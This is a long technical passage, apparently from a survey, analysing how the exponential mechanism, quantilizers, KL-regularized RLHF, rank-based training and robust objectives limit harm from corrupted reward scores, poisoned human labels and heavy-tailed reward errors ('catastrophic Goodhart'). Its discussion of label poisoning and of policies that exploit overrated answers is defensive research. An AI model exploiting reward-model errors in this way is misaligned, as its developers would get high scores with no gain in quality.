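Language models already use this rule when they sample a token at a positive temperature T, with logits (the model's raw token scores) in place of rewards. Zhao, Li and Wang (2024) point out in *Permute-and-Flip* that, as a result, changing every logit by at most δ changes any token's log probability by at most 2δ/T. This guarantee doesn't hold for always taking the top token, or for sampling from only the k highest-scoring tokens, which has a hard cutoff like a quantilizer's.

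### How far the probabilities can move

The general guarantee takes two steps. Suppose an error changes every score by at most Δ. The factor e^(g(a)/β) in the numerator then changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/β). Z is a sum of such terms, so it also changes by at most that factor, possibly in the opposite direction. The ratio of the two therefore changes by at most e^(2Δ/β), which means that

ε = 2Δ/β.

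If only one score changes, half of this is enough. Suppose action b's score rises by d, where d is at most Δ. The numerator for b grows by a factor of e^(d/β), and Z grows by some factor between 1 and e^(d/β). Action b's probability therefore rises by at most e^(d/β). Every other action keeps its numerator and loses only through the larger Z, so its probability falls by at most the same factor. A fall in b's score is the same change in reverse. For one corrupted value, then,

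ε = Δ/β.

An analysis by Rogers and Steinke (2021), in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, covers both cases at once. For each action, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities. This equals the change in that action's score divided by β, minus the logarithm of the change in Z, which is the same for all actions. The logarithms therefore all lie in an interval whose width is

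(largest change in any score − smallest change in any score) / β,

where a fall counts as a negative change. Rogers and Steinke call this property bounded range. The interval has to include 0, because the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the change and so cannot all rise or all fall. No logarithm can then be further from 0 than the width of the interval, and the width is a valid ε.

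Only the spread of the changes matters, meaning the largest change minus the smallest. If every score rises by 0.3, the spread is 0 and the agent chooses each action with the same probability as before. If one score rises by Δ and the rest stay the same, the spread is Δ. The full 2Δ/β is needed only when some scores rise by Δ while others fall by Δ. In the book poll, an extra voter can only add votes, so the changes lie between 0 and 1 and the spread is 1. Someone who changes a ballot can move a vote from one book to another, which makes the spread 2. Human labels for a reward model are more like the changed ballot, since a comparison that favours one answer over another tends to raise one score and lower the other.

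### Many wrong scores or many wrong records

The number of wrong scores does not appear in the guarantee, only the size of the errors. Suppose β is 0.01 and every one of 10,000 scores is off by up to 0.001. Then ε is 0.2, and no answer becomes more than about 22% likelier than it would be with correct scores. Small inaccuracies spread over the whole reward model are the kind of error that the mechanism handles best. The same errors could move about ten of the hundred answers in a quantilizer's top 1% out of it and bring ten others in, each of them going from zero probability to 1%. (This does little damage, because the answers that trade places are almost equally good.)

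The count does matter when the inputs are data records, such as the reward model's training labels. If one record can shift any score by at most Δ, then k records can shift a score by up to kΔ, and the guarantee weakens from ε to kε. With β = 0.01 and Δ = 0.001, the guarantee allows one bad record to change an action's probability by a factor of up to 1.2, ten records by up to 7.4, and a hundred by up to nearly 500 million. Fioretto and colleagues call this group privacy, and they treat this gradual, predictable weakening as something any good definition of privacy should provide. The weakening is gradual in ε, but the factor by which probabilities can change grows exponentially with ε.

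If all scores must lie between 0 and 1, ε also has a ceiling, however many records are bad. No score can rise or fall by more than 1, so the spread of the changes is at most 2 and ε is at most 2/β. This limit is useful at β = 1, where even changing every score cannot change any probability by more than a factor of 7.4. At β = 0.01 the ceiling is 200, which is too high to matter in practice.

### From sensitivity to harm

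Let P be the agent's policy with correct scores and P′ its policy with a corrupted score, and write h(a) for the harm of action a. Harm is never negative, so

Σ P′(a) h(a) ≤ Σ e^ε P(a) h(a) = e^ε × Σ P(a) h(a).

Expected harm with the corrupted score is at most e^ε times expected harm with the correct score. The proof has the same form as the one for quantilizers, except that the agent's own uncorrupted policy replaces the base policy.

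Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a version of this for an attacker who changes up to k training examples. They showed that the attacker can reduce the expected distance between the trained model and the attacker's goal by a factor of at most e^(kε). Swapping the clean and poisoned data in their argument shows that an attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε examples to raise expected harm by a factor of τ. With ε = 0.2, a thousandfold increase requires changing at least 35 examples.

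They also cover the relaxed form of differential privacy, which allows a small additional change δ in any probability. As with total variation, this limits harm only if harm has a maximum, because one changed record can add up to δ times that maximum. Without δ, the inequality holds even if harm has no maximum.

The inequality's weak point is its right-hand side, which describes the same agent with correct scores. That agent may already do a lot of harm. Suppose that in the example with 10,000 answers, the harmful answer really has a quality of 1. Its score of 1 is then correct, because the score by definition leaves out harm. At β = 0.01 the agent gives this answer about 1% of the time, 100 times as often as the base policy does. The differential privacy guarantee does not limit this harm, because no input has changed. A quantilizer's guarantee would at least compare the agent with the base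 policy.

Privacy researchers chose this kind of comparison deliberately. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) describe a smoker whose insurance premiums may rise because a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. The study would have reached the same conclusion without the smoker's data, so differential privacy does not count the higher premium as a breach. This is a sensible way to define privacy, but for an AI system the main concern may be harm that comes from the scores as a whole, which a limit on the effect of any one score does not address.

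If scores are bounded between 0 and 1, no action can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the base policy. This is because the mechanism reproduces the base policy when all scores are equal, and moving from equal scores to the actual ones changes the gap between any two actions' scores by at most 1. The cap is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 3 × 10^43 at β = 0.01.

### What the randomness costs

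With n equally likely actions, the mechanism's average score falls short of the highest score by at most

β × ln n.

The main step in Smith's proof bounds the probability of choosing an action whose score is more than β(ln n + t) below the top score. Each such action is less than e^(−t)/n times as likely as the best action, and there are fewer than n of them. Their total probability is therefore less than e^(−t), so large shortfalls are exponentially rare. If the base policy is not uniform, one over its probability of taking the best action replaces n. The agent then loses little if the base policy would sometimes take the best action, but may lose a lot if it almost never would.

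For 10,000 answers, ln n is about 9.2, so the bound on the loss is 0.092 at β = 0.01 and 9.2 at β = 1. The second bound is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1 when scores are between 0 and 1.

Part of the loss is unavoidable for any rule with the same ε. If all 10,000 answers score 0, at least one has a probability of no more than 1 in 10,000. If that answer's score then rises to 1, only one score has changed, so the rule can make the answer at most e^ε times as likely. At ε = 1, the agent therefore gives this one good answer fewer than three times in 10,000. To give it half the time, the agent needs an ε of at least 8.5. The exponential mechanism needs 9.2, so it is close to the best possible here.

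The argument works because a rule that uses only scores must treat a corrupted 1 and a genuine 1 the same way. Any protection it has against a single false high score therefore also reduces its response to a single true one.

For data records, *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) gives the general result. When one record can change a score by 1, any ε-private choice among m options must lose on the order of ln(m)/ε in the worst case. The exponential mechanism matches this up to a constant factor. The paper credits the result to *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Selection* (Steinke and Ullman, 2017), which also proves a tight bound for choosing the best k items. The ln(m)/ε error remains the benchmark for newer methods. *Nearly-Optimal Private Selection via Gaussian Mechanism* (2025) examines whether methods that only add Gaussian noise to low-sensitivity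 quantities can come close to it.

### Permute-and-flip

The constant factor can be improved somewhat. In *Permute-and-Flip*, McKenna and Sheldon (2020) proposed a rule that goes through the actions in random order, flips a biased coin for each, and takes the first action whose coin lands heads. The coin for action a lands heads with probability e^((g(a) − g*)/β), where g* is the highest score. This probability is 1 for the highest-scoring action, so the rule always selects an action.

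If permute-and-flip drew a random action each time and allowed repeats, it would be exactly the exponential mechanism. It does better because it never retries an action it has rejected. For two tokens whose scores differ by 3β, Zhao and colleagues' formulas give the worse token a probability of 4.7% under ordinary sampling and 2.5% under permute-and-flip.

McKenna and Sheldon proved that permute-and-flip has the same privacy guarantee as the exponential mechanism at the same temperature, and that its average loss is never higher and can be as little as half. They also proved, for scores on an evenly spaced grid, that no rule that treats all actions alike and responds sensibly to higher scores does better than permute-and-flip on some sets of scores without doing worse on others. For ε of about 0.96 or more, no such rule has a lower loss averaged over a representative range of these scores.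 In a test on real data of finding the most common of 1,024 categories, the exponential mechanism's average error at ε = 0.04 was 1.84 times that of permute-and-flip.

They also found that both rules do worst when one action is good and many others are equally mediocre. With 10,000 answers at β = 0.01, one scoring 1 and the rest 0.908, the exponential mechanism loses about 0.046 on average, half the bound, and permute-and-flip loses about 0.034.

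Permute-and-flip gains almost nothing in the running example, where scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At β = 0.01, about one coin in a hundred lands heads, so permute-and-flip usually stops after trying a hundred or so of the 10,000 answers. Drawing with repeats would rarely pick the same answer twice in so few tries. Permute-and-flip also treats all actions alike, so it can't incorporate a base policy that marks some of them as much more trustworthy than others.

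*The Permute-and-Flip Mechanism is Identical to Report-Noisy-Max with Exponential Noise* (2021) proves that the coin flips are equivalent to a simpler procedure, in which the agent adds noise from an exponential distribution to each score and takes the highest result. Permute-and-flip and the exponential mechanism therefore differ only in the shape of the noise.

### The 10,000 answers again

In the running example, the corruption raises one score from 0 to 1, so Δ is 1 and ε for this change is 1/β. The last column shows the score of a quantilizer that gives the corrupted answer equally often.

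| β | ε | Mean score | Chance of the corrupted answer | Mean true quality | Mean score of the matching quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.016% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1% | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 9% | 0.91 | 0.9994 |

At β = 1, the privacy guarantee is meaningful. With correct scores, the agent would give the harmful answer about 0.006% of the time, and the corruption multiplies this by 2.7, the most the guarantee allows. But the mean score is only 0.58, compared with 0.50 for the base policy, so the agent gives up most of what it could gain from using the scores.

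At β = 0.01 the agent performs well and does harm only 1% of the time, but the guarantee is useless because it allows the probability of harm to grow by a factor of about 3 × 10^43. The actual increase is almost exactly that large, because with correct scores the agent would give the harmful answer with a probability of about 4 × 10^(−46). A developer who knew this probability could multiply it by the factor and get 1%, but one who knew only that the uncorrupted agent does harm less than one time in 10,000 would get a bound far above 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

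At β = 0.01, the corrupted answer stays at 1% because the good answers with scores near 1 together have about a hundred times its weight. The value of ε does not depend on these competing answers, since it has to hold for any set of scores.

The quantilizer has the higher mean score in every row because no policy with the same ratio cap can have a higher one. The exponential mechanism's advantage is that it has a finite ε, and small errors change its action probabilities only slightly. When a single value is corrupted by the full range of scores, this advantage helps little unless the agent acts so randomly that it barely uses its scores.

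### Why scores need an upper limit

All of these figures assume that the corrupted score is at most 1. Reward models often have no built-in maximum, and without one, Δ is infinite and no value of β gives a guarantee. Developers can impose limits by clipping, or replacing every score above a chosen maximum with that maximum and every score below a chosen minimum with that minimum.

A corrupted score slightly above 1 can make the agent give the corrupted answer most of the time. Suppose β is 0.01 and the corrupted score is 1.05 instead of 1. The extra 0.05 is five times β, so it multiplies the odds of the corrupted answer by e^5, or about 148. Those odds rise from about 1 to 100 to about 1.5 to 1, so the agent gives that answer about 60% of the time. With a score of 1.1, it does so more than 99% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives the corrupted answer 1% of the time in both cases,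 because it uses only the order of the scores.

Zhang and colleagues proved a relaxed guarantee that holds even when some actions have unlimited sensitivity, provided that the agent is very unlikely to choose any of them. This doesn't help when the corrupted answer's score is too high, because the agent is then likely to choose that answer.

Errors that make a score too low are less dangerous than errors that make it too high. If an answer's score falls to minus a million, the agent stops giving that answer and its probability goes to the others. This can increase harm greatly only if the agent had been giving that answer most of the time. So the upper limit on scores provides most of the protection against harm, although a finite ε requires a lower limit too.

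Clipping also fails if the maximum is far above the scores of good answers. Suppose the prompt is hard, and the correct scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. The developer still clips at 1 and uses β = 0.01, and the corrupted answer has a score of 1. Its score is 50β above the next highest, and its odds against all the other answers combined are about 3 × 10^19 to 1, so the agent gives the harmful answer almost every time. Δ is still 1, so ε is still 100, as it was when the agent chose the corrupted answer 1% of the time. The quantilizer again chooses the corrupted answer 1% of the time.

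If the developer had clipped at 0.5, the corrupted answer would have tied with the best genuine ones, and the agent would have given it about 0.5% of the time. A suitable maximum therefore depends on the prompt. The developer can find one by drawing many answers from the base policy and clipping at, say, the 99th percentile of their scores. All answers in the top 1% then have the same score, and as β shrinks toward 0, the agent picks among them in proportion to their base probabilities. In that limit, the agent is a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and no longer has a finite ε.

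## KL-regularized training: how far one human label can move a language model

Developers who train language models on human feedback rarely set out to use the exponential mechanism, but the usual training objective has it as its solution. For each prompt, the objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

average score under π − β × KL(π ‖ π0).

The KL penalty keeps the model's answers similar to those developers used to train the reward model, and it preserves the base model's language ability.

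To find the best policy, let P be the exponential mechanism weighted by the base policy, so that P(a) = π0(a) × e^(g(a)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

g(a) = β ln Z + β ln(P(a)/π0(a)).

Substituting this for the score in the objective makes the terms with π0 cancel, which leaves

β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ P).

The first term is the same for every π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is P.

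Several rounds of training can move a model further than the β of any one round suggests. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that N rounds at β, each starting from the previous round's policy, have the same optimum as one round at β/N if the scores stay the same. They mention that the Llama 3 models went through several rounds at β = 0.1. With fixed scores, five such rounds would have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.02.

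### From one label to one answer

A human label changes the reward model's scores, which in turn change the probabilities of the language model's answers.

Suppose 1,000 people each compare an answer that has a worked example with one that doesn't, and the reward model learns a single number, the advantage of having the example. If a share p of people prefer the example, the best estimate of the advantage is ln(p/(1 − p)). With 500 votes on each side, the estimate is 0, and switching one vote to the example raises it to 0.004. With 998 votes against 2, it is 6.21, and switching one vote to the example raises it to 6.91. Both 6.21 and 6.91 predict that almost everyone prefers the example, so nearly unanimous labels give only a rough estimate of the advantage.

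In the second step, the odds between the two kinds of answer change by a factor of e^(change in advantage / β). At β = 0.1, the changed vote alters the odds by 4% when the votes are evenly split and by a factor of about 1,000 when they are nearly unanimous.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of d fixed features. They assume that all scores lie between −B and B. Changing one label pulls on the fitted weights by a limited amount, and the other labels hold the weights in place. In the worst case, the other labels all come from pairs whose scores are 2B apart, where people almost always agree, and this puts a factor of e^(2B) into the result. The second step is the privacy proof for the exponential mechanism. For n comparisons, one changed label then gives

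ε = (2 + 2e^(2B)) × k1 × d / (nβ).

The number k1 describes coverage, or how well the comparisons vary every feature. Formally, the squared differences between paired answers, summed along the direction in which they differ least, must total at least n/(k1 × d).

With k1 = 1, 100 features, 100,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Score bound B | ε for one changed label | Largest change in any answer's probability |
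|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | factor of 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | factor of 3 |
| 3 | 8.1 | factor of about 3,300 |
| 5 | 440 | factor of about 10^191 |

The proof drops some factors of 2, and restoring them could make ε up to four times as large, so these values are only order-of-magnitude estimates. B matters far more, since going from B = 1 to B = 5 would require about 2,600 times as many labels to keep the same ε. Larger scores also change the model more at a given β, but raising β to 0.5 to compensate still leaves ε at 88.

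Setting k1 = 1 is also optimistic. If the paired answers almost never differ in some feature, such as whether they contain code, a few labels determine the weight on that feature. If coverage in that feature's direction is a hundredth as large, ε at B = 1 rises from 0.17 to 17.

### Rarely tried actions and the penalty for uncertainty

The effect of coverage is easiest to see in a bandit problem, where an agent chooses among separate actions and estimates each one's reward by averaging past results. Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty of c/√N from the average of an action with N recorded results, so that rarely tried actions score lower. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the least-tried action has N results, adding or removing one record gives

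ε = (1/β) × [4R/(N − 1) + c/(N − 1)^(3/2)].

For R = 1, c = 1 and β = 0.1, this is 0.04 if every action has at least 1,001 results, but 4.3 if even one action has only 11.

The penalty slightly increases ε, because adding or removing a record also changes the penalty. The penalty is meant to make the agent so unlikely to take poorly tested actions that a relaxed guarantee can leave them out by allowing any probability to change by a small additional amount δ.

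However, the relaxed theorem is too strong as printed. Its proof assumes that the action with the highest average reward is also the most-tried one. Suppose action A has a single recorded reward of 1, action B has 10,000 recorded rewards of 0, the two have equal base probabilities, c is 1 and β is 0.01. The agent takes A 73% of the time. If A is tried once more and earns 0, that probability falls to about 3 in a billion. If actions with at most 100 results count as rarely tried, the theorem gives ε = 4.1 and δ = 0.015, which do not allow such a large drop. The penalty protects the agent only if it outweighs any lead in average reward that a rarely tried action could have.

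The relaxed result for language models uses the same step, but the label formula above does not depend on it. The penalty depends on which answers people compared, not on which they preferred, so it does not appear in that formula.

### Four limits of the label guarantee

Real reward models are neural networks, and training changes their features along with their weights. The theorem assumes fixed features, so at best it describes a reward model in which developers fit only the final layer to the labels.

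The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum. For a language model, nobody can compute Z by going through all possible answers, and sampling doesn't help much because rare answers with very high scores dominate the sum. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate of Z would take about 10^40 samples. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, developers use methods such as PPO, which only approximates the optimum. Zhang and colleagues show that if the trained policy gives every answer a probability within a factor of e^s of the optimal one, ε grows by at most 2s. If the probability of even one rare answer is off by a factor of 10, s is 2.3 and ε can grow by up to 4.6, though the average KL divergence would barely change.

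Another limit is that k1 depends on the particular dataset, so a developer can't calculate ε before collecting the prompts and answers. Ordinary differential privacy instead fixes one ε in advance for all possible datasets.

The guarantee covers a single sampled answer. For T answers, the basic bound is Tε, so the bound for a thousand answers at ε = 0.17 is 170. Developers can avoid this growth by randomizing the labels instead. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, keep each label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and reverse it otherwise, much like the coin-flip survey. Everything developers compute from the noisy labels has the same ε, including the trained model and any number of its answers. This guarantee doesn't require a linear reward model or exact optimization.

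Label noise makes the reward model less accurate. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, n noisy labels are about as useful as n × [(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)]² clean ones, so 100,000 noisy labels are equivalent to about 21,000 clean ones at ε = 1 and about 700 at ε = 0.17. They prove that, for small ε, no method can do better in general, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

### When every label is right and the score is wrong

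A small label ε means the trained model would have been nearly the same if one person had answered differently. But many reward model errors don't come from any one person's answer. If most raters like apologies, the reward model will overrate apologies even if any single label is removed. A reward model can also extrapolate badly to an unusual answer even when every label is right.

In the example with 10,000 answers, a model trained at β = 0.1 gives the harmful answer 0.1% of the time. If the label ε is 0.17 and the corrupted score comes from bad extrapolation, changing one label can move that probability only to between 0.08% and 0.12%.

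This stability also makes the error harder to fix. Correcting the score from 1 to 0 would reduce the answer's probability by a factor of about e^10. With ε = 0.17 per label, developers would have to change at least 60 labels to achieve that. (An attacker who changes many labels is a separate problem.)

### Regularization as a game against an adversary

The KL penalty does offer some protection against wrong scores, whatever their cause. Imagine that the developer first chooses a policy, and an adversary then lowers the score of each action a by an amount D(a). A negative D(a) raises the score. The adversary has to satisfy

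Σ π0(a) × e^(D(a)/β) ≤ 1.

For any policy π, Jensen's inequality gives

Σ π(a) × ln[π0(a) × e^(D(a)/β) / π(a)] ≤ ln Σ π0(a) × e^(D(a)/β) ≤ 0,

and rearranging the left side shows that the policy's average loss, Σ π(a) D(a), is at most β × KL(π ‖ π0). If the true reward is one of the permitted alterations of the score, its average is therefore at least

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π0).

This is the quantity that KL-regularized training maximizes, so the regularized policy is the developer's best choice against this adversary.

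*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) derives the equivalence for single decisions, with an adversary who incurs an exponentially growing penalty for altering scores. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) converts this penalty into the limit above and extends the analysis to sequences of decisions. The worst permitted alteration is D(a) = β ln(π(a)/π0(a)), so the adversary subtracts most from the scores of the actions whose probability has risen by the largest factor.

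In one of the paper's examples, two actions score 1.1 and 0.8. With equal base probabilities and β = 0.1, the best policy takes the first action 95% of the time. The adversary responds by lowering the first score by 0.064 and raising the second by 0.236. Both actions are then worth 1.036, so the developer would gain nothing by changing the policy.

This adversary can't lower one score without raising others. If D(b) is positive for some action b, the average of e^(D(a)/β) exceeds 1 unless other scores go up. Even then, b's score can't fall by more than β × ln(1/π0(b)). For one of 10,000 equally likely answers, that limit is 0.092 at β = 0.01 and 0.92 at β = 0.1. The corruption in the running example overstates the true quality by 1, so correcting it would take a larger drop than the adversary can make at either setting.

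The bound still has some value when the average of e^(D(a)/β) is some number C above 1. Subtracting β ln C from every D(a) restores the limit, so the guarantee weakens by β ln C. For the running example this gives:

| β | Guaranteed mean quality | Actual mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

At β = 0.01, the corrupted answer contributes e^100 to the average, and its base probability offsets only a factor of 10,000 of that. The KL guarantee therefore suits small errors spread over many answers much better than one large error. (If errors are heavy-tailed, the average can be infinite, and there is no guarantee at all.)

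Experiments with altered rewards give modest support for regularization. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) describes agents trained on deliberately altered rewards in simulated control tasks and tested on the true rewards. On HalfCheetah, a running task, performance was better with some regularization than with none, but fell again with too much.

### Other adversaries and other penalties

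*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lets the adversary pick any true reward that has a given correlation with the score under the base policy. This different assumption about the errors leads to a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average ratio of new to base probability under the new policy, minus 1. The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to large ratios on rare actions. Raising an action's probability from one in 10,000 to one in 100 barely affects the KL divergence but gives a chi-squared divergence of about 0.98.

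In the running example, the scores and the true qualities have a correlation of 0.9994. For the KL-regularized policy at β = 0.01, the bound from Liu and colleagues guarantees a mean quality of 0.92, while the KL argument guaranteed only 0.05. The policy and the error are the same, so a weak guarantee may only mean that its assumption describes the error poorly.

The correlation would be hard to measure, though, because a test on random answers would probably miss the corrupted one and make the correlation look perfect. The bound also gives no guarantee about actions the base policy never takes, because the correlation doesn't constrain their true rewards.

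*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an adversary a limited budget for changing scores. If the budget limits the sum of all changes, the adversary can lower a policy's average reward by at most the budget times the probability of the policy's most likely answer. This kind of budget fits a single corrupted value well. With a budget of 1, a policy that picks evenly among a hundred answers loses at most 0.01. But the paper minimizes regret, and the adversary can also cause regret by raising the value of an answer the policy rarely picks, ideally one that already has a high score. The same policy can then have a regret of about 1, because it picks the newly valuable answer at most 1% of the time.

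None of these adversaries takes into account how certain the reward model is about each score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a range of possible scores for each answer, and let an adversary shift that range downward at a cost. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the agent should use

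μ − σ²/(2β)

in place of the score. Suppose two answers both have a mean score of 0.9, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other of 0.4. At β = 0.1, their adjusted scores are 0.85 and 0.1, which makes the uncertain answer about 1,800 times less likely relative to the other. Standard KL-regularized training would treat them alike.

The adjustment works only if the reward model is uncertain where it is wrong. Developers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ, but the models can share an error. If they all overrate apologies, their scores are similar and the penalty is small. Very small values of β cause another problem because they can push the adjusted score below every model's score.

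### Training on ranks

Matrenok and colleagues replace each answer's score with its rank, the probability that an answer drawn from the base policy scores no higher. They wanted to make Z computable. If scores vary continuously, ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the base policy, whatever the scores look like, so Z is the average of e^(t/β) for t between 0 and 1:

Z = β × (e^(1/β) − 1).

They do not present the method as a safety measure, but a ratio cap follows directly. An answer's probability changes by a factor of e^(rank/β)/Z, and no rank exceeds 1, so the factor is at most

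e^(1/β) / [β × (e^(1/β) − 1)] = 1 / [β × (1 − e^(−1/β))].

For β of 0.1 or less, this cap is almost exactly 1/β. Tied scores only increase Z, so the cap still holds. Expected harm is therefore at most about 1/β times the base level, as with a quantilizer whose q equals β. The quantilizer's average rank is slightly higher, at 1 − β/2 compared with about 1 − β.

Developers who train on ranks instead of raw scores no longer need to find a suitable maximum score for each prompt. On the earlier hard prompt, clipping raw scores at 1 led the model to give the corrupted answer almost every time. Training on ranks at β = 0.01 limits that answer to 1% of responses, and raising its corrupted score to a million would not change this.

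Unlike a quantilizer, the rank-trained policy also has a finite ε. When one answer's score changes, its own rank moves by less than 1, and the ranks of the answers it overtakes move slightly the other way. The largest and smallest changes differ by at most 1, so ε is at most 1/β. At small β this bound is too large to be useful, so the ratio cap provides the protection.

Using ranks discards information about how much better one answer is than another, so a prompt whose answers are all about equally good gets the same push toward its top answers as a prompt with one outstanding answer. Ranks also don't help with reward model errors that many answers share, such as overrating apologies.

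The performance loss appears to be small. Matrenok and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average pass rate on LeetCode programming tests from 20.9% to 32.7%, while the best of three other training methods reached 30.2%. They did not test whether answers' probabilities stayed below the cap in these experiments.

The cap may not hold in practice, because it applies to the exact optimum, and training only approaches that optimum on the answers in the training data. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises the probability of only the top 23% of the base policy's answers. At β = 0.001, it raises only the top 1%. Training with small β therefore mostly lowers the probability of answers, and where the freed probability goes depends on how the network generalizes. Matrenok and colleagues write that there is no explicit control over where it moves. They saw models improve quickly at small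 β and then get sharply worse. Their best results on general chat came at β = 0.0003, where even the exact optimum allows an answer to become about 3,300 times as likely.

They recommend larger values of β and several rounds of training when a model must perform well on many tasks. How the cap grows over those rounds depends on whether developers recompute the ranks. If developers keep the original ranks, two rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.05, and the cap is 20. If they recompute the ranks under the updated policy, an answer that stays at the top can become ten times as likely in each round, so the cap after two rounds is 100.

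## Heavy-tailed reward errors: when a KL penalty stops protecting quality

Suppose the base policy takes some action once in a million times, and the reward model overrates that action by a million points. The average error under the base policy is then only about 1 point. A new policy that takes the action 1% of the time adds about 10,000 points of pure error to its average score, and its KL divergence from the base policy is only

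0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08.

At β = 0.1, the KL penalty for this move is 0.008 points. Training would go much further, because at any β below about 72,000 the best policy takes the overrated action more than half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most once in 10,000 times, which adds at most about 100 points of error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail in this way whenever scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

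### Unlimited score at almost no KL cost

Scores are heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−sx) for every positive s. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails.

The central theorem applies to any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean. For any target average score and any positive limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

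To construct such a policy, pick a high threshold t and let T(t) be the base policy's probability of scoring above it. Raise the total probability of those answers to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same. Each of them scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1/T(t)).

With heavy tails, ln(1/T(t)) grows more slowly than t. The KL penalty therefore falls toward zero as t rises, while the gain stays at or above c, for any c.

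For example, let T(t) be 1/t³ and c be 10. When t is 10,000, the policy raises a probability of 10^(−12) to 0.001, with a KL divergence of about 0.02. When t is a million, the KL divergence is about 0.0003. If T(t) were e^(−t) instead, ln(1/T(t)) would equal t, and the KL divergence would approach 10 as t increased.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that a small KL divergence can only slightly change the average of any light-tailed quantity. If true quality is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed, there are policies whose average score grows without limit while their average quality ends up no higher than the base policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The result also applies to language models that write one token at a time, because the reward depends only on the finished text.

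They don't claim that training must find these policies, which are only one of many families with high scores. Training learns from sampled answers, and a run that samples 100,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of drawing a given one-in-a-million answer.

### Light tails help only if errors are unrelated to quality

When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the KL penalty works well. The best policy weights each answer by e^(score/β), which equals e^(quality/β) × e^(error/β). If errors are independent of quality, the second factor favours no level of quality over another. The policy's average quality is then the same as if the reward model had made no errors, and it keeps rising as β shrinks. (The tails have to be light enough for the average of e^(score/β) to exist at each β.)

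Independence matters as much as the tails. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 2, and all other answers have correct scores. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But an extreme score is far more likely to come from an ordinary answer with a large error than from an outstanding answer, so selecting ever higher scores never raises average quality above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection favours the top of the range from −1 to 1, so the limit is 1.)

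Something similar may happen with real reward models. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports rewards for 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the means and variances suggest that most of the highest-scoring answers may be wrong. For example, suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. A wrong answer is then about 200 times as likely as a correct one to score above 5, even though neither distribution has a heavy tail.

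Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw quality fall under heavy optimization even though open reward models look light-tailed. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, while Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic base policy, Starling's scores also looked roughly normal.

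Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one they found scored only 2.24, and Llama would generate it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.35 and gain only about 0.026 points. (The printed formula gives 0.019, and the published figure fits a base average of −0.33 rather than 0.33.) In the opening example, the same 1% produced a KL divergence of 0.08 and a gain of 10,000 points.

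This is good evidence that the errors the search could find were harmless in this respect, but not good evidence that the tail is light everywhere. A sample of 16,000 answers would miss a one-in-a-million answer about 98% of the time. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) adds that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a parametric model of the tail or check whether their estimates were stable.

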